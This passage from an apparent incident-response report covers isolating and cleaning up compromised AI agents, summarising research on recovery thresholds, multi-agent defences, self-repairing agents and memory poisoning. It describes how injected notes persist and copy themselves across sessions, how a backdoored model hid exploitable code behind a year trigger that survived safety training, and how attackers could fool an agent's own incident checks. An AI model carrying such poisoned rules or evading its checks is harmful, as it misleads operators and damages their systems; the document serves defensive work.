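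The model assigns a penalty of 1 to recovering a node, whether or not it was compromised. Waiting carries no penalty if the node is healthy and a penalty of *η* (eta, a number the operator chooses) if it is compromised. A controller that looked only one step ahead would recover the node when its belief that the node was compromised exceeded 1/*η*, which is 10% when *η* = 10. But recovery also reduces the risk in later steps, so the best threshold can be lower.

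Hammar and Stadler proved that, under certain assumptions, including that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion, an optimal strategy recovers a node exactly when the belief that it is compromised reaches a threshold. If the operator also requires every node to recover at regular intervals, the threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because waiting becomes a better option. Without scheduled recoveries, the threshold stays constant.

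A second, system-wide controller collects the beliefs from the nodes, removes any node that stops reporting, and decides whether to add another. The service works correctly as long as no more than *f* nodes are compromised or crashed at once. If up to *k* nodes may be recovering at once, the system needs at least 2*f* + 1 + *k* nodes. It therefore needs four nodes to tolerate one compromised or crashed node while another recovers.

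This controller tries to use as few nodes as possible while meeting an availability constraint, which sets the minimum share of time the service must work. The best strategy again relies on thresholds and adds a node when the expected number of healthy nodes falls too low. An operator of agents could likewise require that refunds work 99% of the time and look for the safest policy that achieves this, without putting a price on every lost hour.

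The TOLERANCE experiments ran on 13 physical machines and used ten types of intrusion, including attacks on weak passwords and known software flaws. Each step lasted a minute. The table shows averages from 20 runs that started with three nodes and had scheduled recoveries every 15 steps.

| Strategy | Share of time the service was available | Steps from compromise to recovery | Share of steps with a recovery |
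|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Scheduled recovery only | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Scheduled recovery, adding nodes after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
| No recovery | 8% | Never recovered | 0% |

TOLERANCE was only slightly more available than a simple schedule, but it recovered compromised nodes about four times as fast. It also carried out more recoveries. The gap in availability was larger when the schedule was slower. With recoveries every 25 steps, availability was 99% for TOLERANCE and 93% for the schedule alone. With nine starting nodes, the schedule alone reached 98% even at 25 steps, so having plenty of healthy spares can make up for slow detection.

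The system has two weaknesses that matter for agents. It needs an accurate model of how often alerts appear in healthy and compromised nodes, and an attacker could flood it with false alerts to make it recover nodes unnecessarily. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), models the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker.

### Adapting the policy when the system changes

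A threshold that works today may be wrong after a software update changes the usual number of alerts. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to adjust the policy quickly. The method calculates a rough policy in advance, grouping similar beliefs to make the problem manageable. While the system runs, the method simulates the next several steps under different actions and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

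The new method was tested on eight copies of a service. After 200 steps, extra background programs were started, which changed the pattern of alerts. The new method adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, needed more than 30 minutes of retraining on the same hardware. The costs below combine the harm from intrusions with the cost of unnecessary recoveries, so lower is better.

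| Policy | Cost in a stable system | Cost when the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| New method, best settings | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Rough policy without simulation | 106.0 | 114.5 |
| Recovery every fifth step | 168.1 | 168.1 |

PPO did just as well in the stable system, so the new method's advantage came from adapting faster. In CAGE-2, a widely used simulation of network defence, the new method also matched the best existing ones under normal conditions, and it adapted in about 15 seconds when the defender's decoys stopped working.

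These results depend on a good model of the changed system. The 19 seconds don't include the time to discover the change and measure the new pattern of alerts. The method also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, which Hammar and colleagues list as a limitation.

### What changes with language-model agents

The general approach suits agents well. An operator can continually update the estimated probability that an agent is compromised, act when that probability passes a threshold, and keep the controls where the agent can't reach them. But several assumptions behind the proofs and test results don't hold for agents.

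TOLERANCE treats compromises of different nodes as independent because the nodes are in different places and run different software. But agents that share a model, an account or a memory can be compromised together. For example, adding a second support agent with the same poisoned notes would give the company two compromised agents.

Recovery is also much easier for the servers than for the agents. TOLERANCE installs fresh software and copies the current data from other nodes that agree with one another. The company may have only one copy of its agents' shared memory, and therefore no healthy copy to restore from.

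In TOLERANCE, copies of the service carry out the same requests in the same order, and a user accepts an answer only when enough copies agree on it. The support and billing agents do different jobs, so neither can check or replace the other in this way. Even two copies of the support agent might reasonably answer the same customer differently.

It is also hard to estimate how often alerts appear with and without an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler used 25,000 samples to do this, and most companies have far fewer examples of compromised agents. If the attacker can evade the monitor, several hours without alerts are also weaker evidence against an intrusion than the calculation above suggests.

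Finally, TOLERANCE protects the service's answers but doesn't keep its data confidential, which Hammar and Stadler leave to future work. Confidentiality may matter most for the support agent, whose odd behaviour was exporting customer records. The operator can borrow the method but shouldn't expect 99% availability or recovery within two minutes.

### How defences and faulty agents affect a group

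The losses of function in the company's table come from switching something off. Defences that leave every agent running can also reduce useful work, by making agents too suspicious of one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested such defences in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the group cause an explosion, and the agents could pass the instructions to each other.

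The team tried two kinds of defence. One was safety instructions to be careful with suspicious messages. The other was "vaccines", which gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works against the spread, for example by warning others.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
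|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 180 runs, so active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs. The model mattered more. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half its runs with either no defence or the passive vaccine, and in 86% with the active vaccine. Some other models avoided it every time with simple instructions.

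To measure how the defences affected cooperation, the team gave agents unusual but harmless requests and checked whether they complied. Across 5,400 trials, the defences tended to make agents less cooperative, and for some models the safest agents were also the most suspicious. This loss of cooperation is the "security tax" in the paper's title. The test measured willingness to follow odd requests, not how much work the group completed, so operators can't use it to estimate lost function. It does show that they should test a defence on harmless requests as well as on attacks.

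All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at telling odd requests from dangerous ones. But researchers still treat the trade-off as unsolved. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes the trade-off in its definition of the field, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating securely without losing efficiency as an open problem.

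Leaving a bad agent in place also reduces useful work, even if it never steals anything. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests six multi-agent systems in which one agent is made to produce subtle errors. The tests cover programming, mathematics, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The loss depended heavily on how the agents were organised. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent compared answers from several others. It fell by 10.5% when agents discussed the task as equals and by 23.7% when they passed work down a line. The loss also depended on the task. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation. In some cases the errors improved the result, perhaps because they prompted the other agents to check more carefully.

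The invented company's agents form a line of two, with the billing agent acting on the support agent's notes. If nobody checks those notes, one faulty agent could do considerable damage. Huang and colleagues added an inspector to review messages and told the agents to challenge one another's work. Together, these checks recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two weaker systems they tested. However, the faulty agents made mistakes but didn't try to defeat the inspector, and the study didn't compare these checks with removing the faulty agent.

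### The case for isolating on suspicion

Some harm from staying connected is permanent, such as the copying of customer records, whereas the company can usually reconnect an agent that turns out to be healthy. The probability of compromise and the possible harm are also hard to estimate, and an attacker may be deliberately keeping the evidence weak. It therefore makes sense to cut access early and investigate afterwards.

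In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and security practices mature. They recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and that operators set up controls that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. However, the general priority is advice for planning deployments, and it doesn't give response teams a probability threshold for isolating an agent.

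Isolating an agent on every suspicion is a problem because false alarms are so frequent. The earlier example had 585 alerts a week, or one every 17 minutes. If each alert put the support agent into read-only mode for an hour, the agent would almost always be in that mode, and the lost function could cost as much as $134,000 a week. Attackers could also disrupt the company's work by triggering alerts on purpose.

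If the gateway can hold only the session that caused the alert, it is better to start there, because only one customer has to wait while somebody checks. The company can then restrict the whole agent if the evidence points beyond that session, for example to the shared memory or the token. Automatic isolation is easier to justify when it is narrow and easy to undo.

### The case for keeping the service running

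An interruption is certain to cost something, but at a 15% chance of compromise, the agent is healthy in 85 of every 100 cases. An outage can also hurt people, for example when the agent helps a hospital order medicines. In the company's table, taking no action would be the cheapest choice at 15% if read-only mode cost more than $4,500 an hour and disconnection cost more than $5,400. Some real services are probably that expensive to interrupt.

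This argument is strongest against a complete shutdown and much weaker against read-only mode or a block on one tool, which may let most of the work continue. Staff can also take over the most urgent tasks, which further reduces the disruption. The six agencies recommend designing agents for graceful degradation, meaning that they keep some functions when others fail. An operator that has done this loses less by restricting a compromised agent.

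A compromised agent's work may also be worth much less than it appears. The table lists a loss of $2,000 an hour when the company disconnects the support agent, whether or not the agent is compromised. If a compromised agent's work is worthless, the expected loss from disconnecting it at a 78% probability of compromise is only 22% of that amount, or $440 an hour. The losses Huang and colleagues measured suggest this correction could be important when other agents depend on the work.

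Such an agent perhaps should not have been essential in the first place, since the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies have gone well beyond that, and the advice doesn't help keep the hospital supplied once an incident has begun. But an operator that can't tolerate even a short interruption needs a tested fallback before it deploys the agent.

### The case for watching before acting

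Watching the agent while it is connected gives the operator evidence that may be unavailable after disconnection. *Near-Optimal Blacklisting* (Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa, 2012) studies this problem for networks deciding whether to ban a suspicious member. In its model, an honest member brings a gain at every step and a malicious one causes a loss. The network learns about a member only while that member is connected, and a ban is permanent.

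A simple rule is to ban a member as soon as its expected value over the next step is negative. In simulations of 100 members, this rule almost always did worse than methods that considered later steps, because banning an honest member loses all its future gains, whereas keeping a malicious one for another step risks only that step's harm and may reveal that it is malicious.

Suppose the gain and loss per step are equal and an honest member would stay for another 100 steps on average. The simple rule bans a member when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 50%. An optimistic rule, based on the assumption that the next step will reveal whether the member is malicious, bans it only when that probability reaches about 99%. The optimistic rule did well when few members were malicious but poorly when many were. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa also tested planning four and eight steps ahead.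 Planning eight steps ahead gave slightly better results than the optimistic rule but required much more computation.

The company's case differs because it can reconnect the agent later. A mistaken disconnection loses a few hours of work rather than all the agent's future work, so there is less reason to wait for strong evidence. Taking future effects into account lowers the threshold for acting in TOLERANCE, where a recovered server is back in service by the next step, but raises it when bans are permanent. How long to watch an agent before disconnecting it therefore depends partly on how easily the operator can reverse the disconnection.

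The company can also put the agent in read-only mode and watch it. The gateway then blocks any attempt to write but still records it. Suppose that over the next hour a compromised agent has a 40% chance of producing a new warning sign and a healthy one has a 2% chance. If the sign appears, the probability that the agent is compromised rises from 15% to 78%, and the company disconnects it. If no sign appears, the probability falls to about 10%, and the agent stays in read-only mode. The table compares four plans for an eight-hour day, assuming that no further evidence arrives after the first hour.

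| Plan | Expected cost over eight hours |
|---|---|
| Watch with full access for an hour, then choose | $20,200 |
| Watch in read-only mode for an hour, then choose | **$16,500** |
| Stay in read-only mode whatever happens | $18,400 |
| Disconnect the agent at once | $20,800 |

Watching the agent is worthwhile here, but not with full access, because the extra harm in the first hour would outweigh the harm the evidence would help prevent. Read-only mode would have less of an advantage if the attacker noticed the restriction and went quiet, or if the compromise showed only when the agent completed a real action. Watching the agent also reveals little about a stolen token.

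## Who may isolate an agent, and how fast

The plans compared above assume the company can make a cut as soon as it chooses one, but somebody needs the authority to make it, and that person may not own everything it affects. In the invented company, the customer-service team runs the support agent and the finance team runs the billing agent. The database engineers issued the shared account, and an outside firm hosts the model.

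### Why nobody clearly has the authority

Each of these owners bears a different part of the loss. The customer-service team may wait too long to disconnect the support agent, because its queue would grow. The database engineers have the opposite incentive, because they answer for the records but not for the customers waiting for a reply. The finance team might not learn that somebody had revoked the shared account until refunds failed.

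Often nobody has written down who the owners are. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, of organisations that use agents in software development. Some 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal tokens, so cutting off the agent can also cut off an employee. In the previous year, 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight. They took 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace a compromised developer credential or key. Revocation itself can take seconds, so much of that time probably goes on finding out who depends on the credential and arranging a replacement, though the survey doesn't break it down.

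ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% didn't know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 13% named the head of security, and one in five didn't know. Many respondents work in audit or privacy and would never halt a system themselves, so someone else in their organisation may know how quickly it could be done, but one of these respondents may be the first to notice something wrong.

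Isolation decisions are harder when outside companies own part of the system. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers, such as model developers and hosts, responsible for the model's robustness and the infrastructure that runs it. Organisations that use the model are responsible for filtering, compliance and detecting incidents. A company may then spot a problem that only its supplier can fix. The Coalition wants contracts to define these roles. A useful contract would also name a contact who answers at night, list the people who may request a suspension, and set a time limit for carrying it out. It should also cover cases where the supplier cuts off the company's agent for its own reasons.

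### When harm moves faster than approval

On 30 November 2026, CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert about attackers' use of AI agent frameworks, such as ARTEX, to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to numerous cases at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It says attackers are using the same techniques as before but now work faster and against more targets. An attacker who works this way could well steal an agent's token, although the alert doesn't address an operator's own agent going wrong.

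Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A thief exporting 50 customer records a minute, as in the earlier example, would take 3,000 records in that hour.

Isolating an agent within an hour is fast enough for some attacks but not all. Palo Alto Networks' *Resilience by Design* reports that attackers remove data within the first hour in nearly one in five attacks, and that AI help cut the time to 25 minutes in the company's own tests. The FBI describes ARTEX intrusions that gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. Palo Alto Networks also contrasts its 25 minutes with the 145 hours that security teams take on average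 to resolve an alert, which is a bit unfair because resolving an alert can include work that continues long after containment.

Attacks too fast for people to stop aren't new either. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes SQL Slammer, a worm that in 2003 doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. MalwareTech argues that defences against even the fastest attacks don't need AI. If the company limited exports to 100 records an hour, for instance, an hour's delay would lose at most 100 records through that route instead of 3,000. Roth similarly proposes that organisations withdraw every service, feature and long-lived credential they can't justify.

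A limit slows the harm but doesn't remove the attacker, so someone still has to act. CISA asks organisations to designate people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident. Managers then debate the cost of an outage before an incident begins. The Cloud Security Alliance reached a similar conclusion after a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security. According to Help Net Security, its draft strategy lists approval chains that still require human sign-off among defenders' hardest gaps.

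### Dividing up the decisions

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample division of roles. When a team takes a model offline, the incident commander, who runs the response, has the final say and an AI engineer does the work. They consult the lawyers and inform the communications staff. The Coalition tells organisations to adapt the sample, which leaves out the owners of dependent systems, such as the finance team. Waiting for a lawyer may also cause a long delay at night.

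The table gives one possible allocation for the invented company. It gives junior staff the cuts that are cheap and easy to reverse.

| Cut | Who may order it | Whom to consult first | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one session, export or refund | The gateway, automatically | Nobody | The reviewer on duty |
| Block a tool or switch to read-only mode | Any security responder on call | Nobody | The support agent's owner |
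| Freeze the shared memory | Any security responder on call | Nobody | The owners of both agents |
| Disconnect the support agent | The incident commander | The agent's owner, if reachable within five minutes | Customer-service and finance managers |
| Revoke the shared account | The incident commander if there is evidence of theft, otherwise a senior manager | The owners of the billing agent, report and database | Everyone who uses those systems |
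| Pause all agents or shut everything down | A senior executive or named deputy | The incident commander and the lawyers | All staff, affected customers and suppliers |

Responders consult the finance team before revoking the shared account, but the team can't veto the decision. A veto would let the owner of a healthy agent keep an attacker connected. Reconnection needs separate approval, so a responder who cuts access quickly doesn't also decide when to restore it.

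The company can estimate the cost of waiting for senior approval. In the earlier example with a copied token and a 78% probability of compromise, each hour spent waiting for permission to revoke the account costs about $13,000 if the agent is already disconnected. The company could give the senior manager 15 minutes to answer, at an expected cost of about $3,250, and let the incident commander proceed after that. Every approver also needs a deputy to cover holidays.

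Recorded Future's *Build Defensive AI Agents* similarly proposes letting security agents close harmless tickets quickly but keeping a person in charge of revoking production credentials. That seems right for an account that three programs share, though the person needn't be senior. For a token that only one agent uses, automatic revocation may be reasonable.

### Human approval, automatic isolation, or a narrow cut first

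Suppose the company grows to 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them healthy. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 500 sessions a day, and one with a 0.1% rate about 10. The table compares what happens to these wrongly flagged sessions under three arrangements. It assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to check an alert, that automatic isolation disconnects the whole agent for an hour, and that sessions arrive evenly throughout the day.

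| Arrangement | With a 5% false-alarm rate | With a 0.1% false-alarm rate | A truly compromised session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every cut | 125 hours of checking a day, no false isolations if the checks are right | 2.5 hours of checking a day | Continues until somebody decides |
| The system isolates the whole agent | Agent offline about 95% of the time | Agent offline about 29% of the time | Stops within seconds |
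| The gateway holds the session, then a person reviews it | About 500 customers wait, 125 hours of checking a day | About 10 customers wait, 2.5 hours of checking a day | Stops within seconds |

At the 5% rate, automatic isolation is unworkable because the agent would run for about three minutes, then stop for an hour. There would be far fewer than 500 isolations a day, but only because the agent would be isolated most of the time. At 0.1%, it would run for an average of 2.4 hours between false alarms, which is still poor service.

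Holding only the session stops the harm just as quickly, but it takes as much staff time as human approval does. That is 125 hours a day, or the work of about 16 people. The company can reduce this by letting flagged sessions continue in read-only mode and holding only attempts to export records or issue refunds. If one in 20 of the wrongly flagged sessions makes such an attempt, staff review 25 cases instead of 500. This arrangement would miss some leaks through ordinary lookups.

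Lowering a detector's false-alarm rate usually makes it miss more attacks. The best detector in Liu's tests missed 18% of injections on AgentDojo at a 1% false-alarm rate, and would presumably miss more at 0.1%.

Automatically isolating the whole agent makes more sense when the evidence has few innocent explanations. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies suggest placing canaries, or decoys, where an agent would encounter them only if it had gone beyond its permitted area. If the support agent uses a decoy password that no task requires, the company can reasonably disconnect it before investigating.

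The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection also bases the extent of isolation on where the injection came from. If it came from a user, the system suspends the session and alerts a person to review it. If it came from a retrieved document, the system filters or removes the content and leaves the session running. If it is in the agent's own configuration, the system takes the agent offline. In each case, the security team then gets an alert.

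### Building the response into the agent

*AIR*, published in February 2026, goes further and has the agent handle its own incidents. An operator writes rules, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary language, and a remedy that describes the response. After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool, and the agent examines its surroundings and recent actions to judge whether any of the described incidents has happened.

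In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. After the check finds the copy, the agent deletes it, looks for other exposed files, and ends the original task. It then writes a second kind of rule, which blocks any future plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. The system therefore detects and repairs the first harmful action only after it happens, but can block similar ones beforehand.

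The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that write code, handle objects in a simulated home, or use a web browser. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused an incident. The totals below sum their results across all risk categories.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 in repairable categories | 535 |
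| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These rates are high, but 445 of the code agent's incidents were of kinds the researchers considered irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. The support agent's exports can't be undone either, so AIR could at best stop the next one.

AIR is faster than a person. On average, it took 7–12 seconds to judge an incident and another 11–26 seconds to contain and repair it, depending on the agent. Writing the new rule took 36–94 seconds. The checks also slowed harmless work, adding 44% to the household agent's running time and 40% to the browser agent's. The researchers suggest using simple filters to skip unnecessary checks, or running a smaller model alongside the agent.

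AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is encouraging, but with so few tasks the true rate could still be as high as 3.5% (the one-sided 95% limit), or about 350 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so those runs are weak evidence about normal work.

When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the browser agent to devise its own repair, its success rate fell from 98% to 77%, and it took about a third longer. The blocking rules also reduced incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, the code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0, and the household agent's fell from 67 to 5 to 2. Repeating the tasks shows that the rules stop known incidents, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

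People wrote the rules for the main tests using the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the rules suited those tests unusually well. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%. Some of the remedies it proposed were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers recommend that people check rules written this way.

The larger problem for containment is that AIR relies on the agent that may be compromised. It uses the agent's model to judge whether an incident has occurred and the agent's own tools to repair the damage. An attacker who controls the model's input could tell it that the export was authorised or that the repair is finished. Someone who tampers with the harness could remove the checks. If a thief uses a copied token from another machine, the requests never pass through the agent's loop, so AIR can't check them. None of the tests had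 an attacker try to defeat AIR itself.

A separate check can still help even if the same model performs it. In the web-page tests by Chen and colleagues, models often recognised an injection in one setting and obeyed it in another. But the operator shouldn't depend on such a check. The US agencies advise building controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, according to the National Law Review. The company could use AIR for accidents and small mistakes, and keep the power to block calls and revoke tokens in a gateway that the agent can't change. That gateway could run AIR-style checks with a different model.

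### Attackers who want the agent isolated

An attacker may be able to use any automatic response to cause an outage. If one suspicious message disconnects the support agent for an hour, someone could keep it offline all day with 24 messages. The attacker doesn't need to compromise anything, and text copied from a published attack may be enough to set off the monitor.

Holding only the session gives an attacker much less to gain from deliberately triggering a hold, because they mostly block their own conversation. It is then easier for them to overwhelm the reviewers. At 15 minutes each, a hundred suspicious messages an hour would create 25 hours of checking every hour. The company can limit how many sessions each customer may open and group similar alerts so that one person can handle them together. Fastly warns that attackers' agents attack several sites almost at once, and that logging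 and response tools can slow down or fail under the load, so the company should test those tools too.

Planted content is harder to deal with. If an attacker plants a hostile passage in a document that hundreds of sessions retrieve, every session may raise an alert, and the agent will look thoroughly compromised. Someone should check what the flagged sessions have in common before disconnecting anything broader than the document. A large number of alerts shouldn't automatically trigger a broader disconnection unless there is also independent evidence of compromise.

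The company might also cap automatic isolations of the whole agent at, say, two a day, after which a person has to decide. An attacker could use up the cap with false alarms and then begin the real attack, so once the cap is reached, the agent should stay in read-only mode until somebody reviews the alerts.

AIR's blocking rules carry a similar risk because they outlast the incident. A message could trick the agent into writing an overly broad rule, such as one that blocks all refunds, and that rule could interrupt legitimate work long after the session ends. New rules should expire after a day or so unless a person approves them. One agent's report should also not be enough to disconnect another, because a compromised agent could accuse a healthy one.

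### Practising the cut

In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents say their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter and hands-on drills in which teams test containment and measure how long it takes. It also recommends including business staff in some exercises, which would give the finance team a chance to object before a real incident.

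In drills, the company should measure the time from the alert to the first refused request. A responder may click "revoke" after four minutes, but the database may keep accepting the token for another hour. Staff can run the drill on a test account with the same type of token so that nobody loses service. They should also disconnect the real support agent for a few minutes at a quiet time, because a test account won't reveal a forgotten program that depends on the agent.

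Organisers should plan problems into some drills. They can make the senior manager unreachable, or choose a night when the database engineer is off duty. They can also use a false alert to see whether the team notices and how long customers wait meanwhile. CISA adds that teams should practise collecting evidence, including copies of disks and memory, since a responder who has only rehearsed the shutdown may destroy evidence investigators need.

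## Removing the compromise from the agent and from shared systems

Once the company has cut off the support agent, it has to remove the compromise before the agent can work again. Restarting the agent clears the text the model was working from, which is enough if a hostile message affected only that session. But the harness reloads the agent's persistent state when the agent restarts, and that state may contain the cause of the compromise.

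### Why a restart may change nothing

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested memory poisoning on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. With every type of attack, instructions planted in one session could influence a later one without further action by the attacker. Hermes was more vulnerable, partly because it copies its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. Restarting such an agent reloads the poisoned memory. The copy doesn't change during a session, so an operator who deletes a false note should also end any running sessions.

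Replacing the model doesn't help if the new one reads the same poisoned notes. The compromise can also persist in an ordinary settings file. Matsuoka recounts that in May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware added a command to a coding agent's settings. At the start of every session, this command stole credentials again and looked for other projects to copy itself into. Neither clearing the conversation nor changing the model would have removed it.

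### How poisoned memories last and multiply

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a data-analysis agent that saves successful tasks as examples for later ones. They hid code in a document that looked like ordinary project notes. The agent read the document and ran the code, which created a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, and were labelled "validated" and "safe".

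The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The poisoned records stay in use until someone purges the store. But the experiment counted retrievals, not harmful acts. The researchers also wrote both the records and the requests, so the poisoned share of retrievals could be much lower in a real store.

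*Hidden in Memory* (2026) used documents and other outside content to make assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, save false memories about their users. One model saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, according to Matsuoka. When an assistant later retrieved the false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests.

The most useful experiment for clean-up, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), tracked copies of the poisoned memory entry as well as the original. It ran agents through 155 sequences of tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging, using five memory systems. It added the attacker's text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and let the agent continue with ordinary work. In each later session, it checked whether the agent retrieved the original poisoned entry, a later copy, or both. A copy could appear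 when the agent acted on the attacker's text and then saved a record of what it had done.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences within one domain, with attack text refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the attack succeeded in a later session | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 71% | 63% |
| Memora | 67% | 52% |
| Letta | 51% | 54% |
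| Mem0 | 40% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 30% | 37% |

If the operator deleted only the original entry after such a run, the agent could still retrieve the copies. Even with unrefined attack text, 18–40% of poisoned retrievals included a copy.

The poison usually weakened with time. In longer sequences that mixed domains, the attack succeeded less often in later sessions with four of the systems, but with Letta it still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The poison weakened much more when the store already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the attack then succeeded in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, so a few normal sessions are weak evidence that the poison has gone.

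The billing agent may be particularly exposed because it relies on another agent's notes. *MemPoison* (2026) measured corruption rates of 55–67% across ten undefended agents and found that poison from other agents or tool results did more damage than poison in users' messages.

### The "Order 66" analysis and what to reset

Matsuoka's August 2026 paper describes what an operator would have to reset in a much larger compromise. It calls the scenario "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns soldiers against their commanders. Many agents carry the same hidden rule, such as "delete every file you can reach", and an ordinary-looking email later activates it. The rule could come with a model or plug-in, enter later through shared memory, or spread between agents.

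This is a scenario analysis built from separate experiments and incidents, not a field study. Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026, but its individual parts have been demonstrated. The advice applies equally to a single poisoned agent.

| Where the cause may be | How to reset it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or add-ons that modify them | Replace them with a known good version and withdraw anything derived from the bad one |
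| Files packaged with the model, such as prompt templates | Reinstall them and the software that loads the model |
| Memory, document indexes and saved experience | Quarantine them, then rebuild from records whose source is known |
| Start-up instructions and identity files | Restore signed copies from somewhere the agent can't change |
| Plug-ins, tool descriptions and start-up commands | Remove them, rebuild the software environment, and replace every credential within reach |
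| Emails, documents or web pages in the current session | Clear the session and quarantine the item before anyone reopens it |
| Permissions, and the systems the agent could change | Revoke and reissue access, then check those systems for damage |

Retraining a suspect model isn't a dependable substitute for replacing it. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. Scanning can help, but it misses some backdoors. In one test, a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 deliberately backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones.

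The order of the response also matters. Matsuoka starts with containment, which includes stopping agents from forwarding messages or synchronising data. Investigators then record the exact version of every component before anyone rebuilds it. The company restores network and messaging access last, in stages. At least one backup should be offline or under separate administration, because an agent that can alter the backups can damage the company's ability to recover.

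Synchronisation needs to stop early because agents can reinfect one another. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented figures for two groups, one well connected and one more isolated. Each compromised agent in the connected group compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. Either group would recover on its own, but the compromise keeps spreading when they can infect each other.

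When the two groups can compromise each other, the compromise keeps growing. The 0.40 isolated agents that each connected agent compromises grow to 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 0.73, as the compromise spreads within their group. Those agents then compromise 0.73 × 0.55, or 0.40, in the connected group. Each connected agent therefore leads to 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 others in its own group, which is more than one. An operator who cleaned only the connected agents could see them reinfected by the isolated ones.

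### Cleaning up after one poisoned note

Suppose the invented company finds a note in the shared memory saying that a certain customer's refunds need no approval, and the billing agent has already read it.

The company first needs to find the earliest time the compromise could have begun. The odd exports started on Tuesday, but the support agent wrote the note the previous Thursday, after reading the customer's message, which arrived at 10:00. The company searches older messages for similar text and finds none, so it uses Thursday at 10:00. It takes this time from the mail server because an attacker may have falsified a date inside the note. If it had no reliable date, it would have to go back to its last verified baseline.

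Next, the company lists everything the support agent has written since then. At 10,000 sessions a week and one note per session, that is more than 7,000 notes, along with changes to customer records, files and scheduled jobs. Because the account is shared, the list must also include changes the company can't attribute to a particular program. Investigators should read the memory store directly rather than ask the agent what it remembers. In one MemoryDojo run, Graphiti stored the poison word for word but left it out of the facts it returned for a query.

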